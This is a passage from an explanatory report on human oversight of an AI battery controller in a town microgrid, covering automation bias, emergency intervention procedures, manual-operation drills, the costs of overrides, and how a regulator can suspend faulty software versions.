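Part of their criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The provider controls the screen's design, but automation bias also depends on motivation and on how an organisation arranges the work, and the provider controls neither. In the example town, the vendor could display a warning about automation bias every morning while the council gave the engineer too little time to read the other information.

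Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because bias is difficult to prove when nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Suppose an engineer had looked at and accepted the plan for the stormy summer night. Emptying the battery was the right choice on most nights, so one blackout would not prove that the engineer relied too much on the software.

Drills can avoid this problem because the trainer knows the right answers. Suppose an engineer reviews 200 simulated recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and accepts 12 of the wrong ones. If the engineer makes only three of the same mistakes when working without the software, the software is probably misleading them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias. A standard could also require a test like this, which would measure the bias itself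 rather than people's awareness of it.

### A written procedure for intervening

CISA and its partners advise operators to add AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing emergency procedures. The example town's version could start with a list of triggers:

| Trigger | Who decides | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Battery will reach its reserve within 21 minutes | On-call engineer | Check that the generator is running or starting |
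| Two measurements of the battery's charge differ by more than 100 kWh | On-call engineer | Switch to the fallback controller and use the lower figure |
| Fallback controller in charge for 30 minutes | On-call engineer | Estimate the length of the outage and check whose power is off |
| Priority load without power | On-call engineer, who informs the council | Send someone to the site |
| Danger to people, such as a fallen line | Anyone on site | Cut power to that part of the network |
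| Same unexplained fault twice in a week | Utility manager, with the vendor | Restore the previous version |

The procedure then has to define a safe state. In connected mode, this is an idle battery, with the main grid covering the town's demand. In island mode, it is a running generator, a battery above its reserve, and no more load than the generator can carry. The stop button should start the fallback controller, because the battery may keep following its last command after the original controller stops. If that command was to discharge at 300 kW, the battery could keep discharging until it was empty.

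The person taking over needs a short summary before any detailed charts. For the winter outage described earlier, it might read: "Island mode since 19:00. Fallback controller in charge since 19:25 because the battery was near its reserve. Battery 875 kWh and steady, diesel 600 kW, fuel for 30 hours. Groups 2, 5 and 6 off, next rotation at 20:25. All readings current." An engineer can read this in half a minute and see that they have no decisions to make for an hour.

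Manual operation means setting the generator's output and switching groups of loads by hand. Droop control and protection keep working, since no person could replace them. An engineer who checks the load every half-hour can't follow it as closely as software can, so manual operation needs more spare capacity. That evening, the fallback controller could run the priority loads and four of the seven groups on the generator's 600 kW. An engineer might connect only three groups to keep 100 kW spare, which leaves one more neighbourhood without power. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check the AI's output by independent means, such as a separate voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an engineer at the site can hear whether the generator is running.

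The learning controller should get control back only when the engineer knows what went wrong or has restored a version without the fault. The two battery measurements should agree, and the charge should be at least 1,050 kWh, the level used earlier for automatic return. For the last hour before the handover, the controller can run in shadow operation so the engineer can check whether its proposals make sense. A named person should then record the decision. If the town can connect to a main grid, the best time for the handover is a quiet weekday while it is connected.

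None of this will work if the engineer has never practised it. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) counts over-reliance and the loss of skills among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and recommends regular training and manual problem-solving. Bose, Podmore and Spanel quote an American requirement that certain operators of the bulk-power system receive emergency training on simulators. The requirement doesn't apply to the town, but the engineer could use the town's digital twin as a simulator. Jhala and colleagues suggest using digital twins this way, and add that generative AI could create realistic rare events for operators to practise on.

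The town could also run the microgrid by hand for one hour every quarter, in connected mode. The controller saves $33,500 a year, or just under $4 an hour, so four hours of drills a year would cost about $15 in lost savings, plus the engineer's time. At least one drill a year should begin with an unannounced phone call at night. If the full response takes 35 minutes instead of 21, the alarm at 300 kW has to sound at 975 kWh instead of 905.

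### When intervening makes things worse

Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors. Suppose 1% of the controller's decisions are bad, and an engineer who reviews every decision corrects 90% of the bad ones but wrongly overrides 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 decisions, the engineer corrects nine of the ten bad ones but spoils about 50 good ones, so the number of bad decisions rises from 10 to about 50. If the engineer instead reviews 1,000 exceptions, half of them bad, the number falls from 500 to 75.

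If p is the share of bad decisions and both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only when

0.9p > 0.05 (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 5%. This is a good argument for supervision by exception, since few ordinary decisions are that likely to be bad. The costs are often unequal, though. If missing a bad decision costs 20 times as much as a needless override, review is worthwhile when p is above about 0.3%. Running the generator for an unnecessary hour at its minimum output costs at most $72 in fuel, so an engineer who is worried about the reserve should not hesitate to start it.

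Other interventions are much harder to undo. If residents phone to complain during the winter outage, the engineer might reconnect all three groups. The battery would then have to supply 300 kW and would be empty in under three hours. If the generator failed after that, the clinic would have no power at all. The decision module should therefore check commands from people as well as from the controller. It can let the engineer deliberately bypass a limit, but it should first show the consequences and then record who did it. Safeguards such as the check that the microgrid is in phase with the main grid should stay on during manual operation, because a tired person is more likely to close the switch at the wrong moment.

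People and software can also work against each other. If the engineer raises the generator's output by 200 kW while the learning controller is still active, the controller may lower it again to save fuel. The engineer sees no effect and repeats the command. Taking over a device should therefore lock the controller out of it, and the screen should show who or what controls each device. A wrong override can also have a lasting effect if the AI tool learns from operators' corrections, as Jhala and colleagues expect some to do.

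An intervention can solve one problem and cause another. Shortly before the Iberian blackout, experienced grid operators damped power swings by reconnecting lines and changing the flows between Spain and France. These measures also raised the network's voltage, and soon afterwards the network collapsed because its voltage was too high. In a microgrid, simulating a command on the digital twin first could reveal some side effects like these, if there are a few minutes to spare.

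### What the regulator can do

A regulator takes days to act, so it can't end an outage in progress, but it can prevent the same fault from causing another one later. It needs to have the legal power to do this before an incident happens. For high-risk systems, the AI Act lets national authorities demand documentation and order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. Most small microgrids will probably fall outside those rules, so the power would have to come from a permit, a grant condition or the contract with the vendor.

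CISA and its partners recommend contracts that specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over disabling them. They also want vendors to disclose any indication that their AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A regulator could make both clauses a condition of approval and reserve the right to order the operator to disable a feature.

It makes sense for the regulator to start by demanding data. For the clock fault, it could require logs from the 12 affected towns within two days, and also logs from 12 similar towns running the older software version. It should also order the vendor to preserve both versions. If the vendor can reproduce and explain the fault, the regulator may only need to set a deadline for fixing it.

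While the cause is still unclear, the regulator can narrow the operating envelope instead of suspending the controller, but this isn't always much cheaper. Raising the reserve from four hours to six would hold back another 400 kWh and cost each connected town about $80 a day at the electricity prices used earlier, compared with about $92 a day in lost savings from suspending the controller and returning to a fixed rule. A limit aimed at the suspected fault costs less. For instance, the regulator could forbid the controller to count on any solar power before nine in the morning while a town is in island mode.

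Suspending a version at every site is justified when it has caused serious harm, or when the same dangerous fault has appeared in several towns and a narrower limit would not contain it. In a precedent from another industry, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, in October 2023, about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The department's case for suspension included an accusation that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

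Cruise could park its cars, but a town still needs electricity, so the order has to specify what takes over. That will usually be the previous version, or the fallback controller if the previous version has the same fault. The towns should switch in small groups, for example ten at a time, an hour apart, because stopping every battery at once would cause the sudden jump in demand described earlier. A town in island mode should normally wait until it has reconnected, unless the fault is more dangerous than switching.

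The order should also say what will end the suspension. For the clock fault, the vendor might have to supply a corrected version that handles all 12 logged cases and passes the usual tests for an update. If several regulators supervise the towns, they should agree in advance that any one of them can impose a short emergency suspension on all sites, including those whose regulator has received no reports of the fault.
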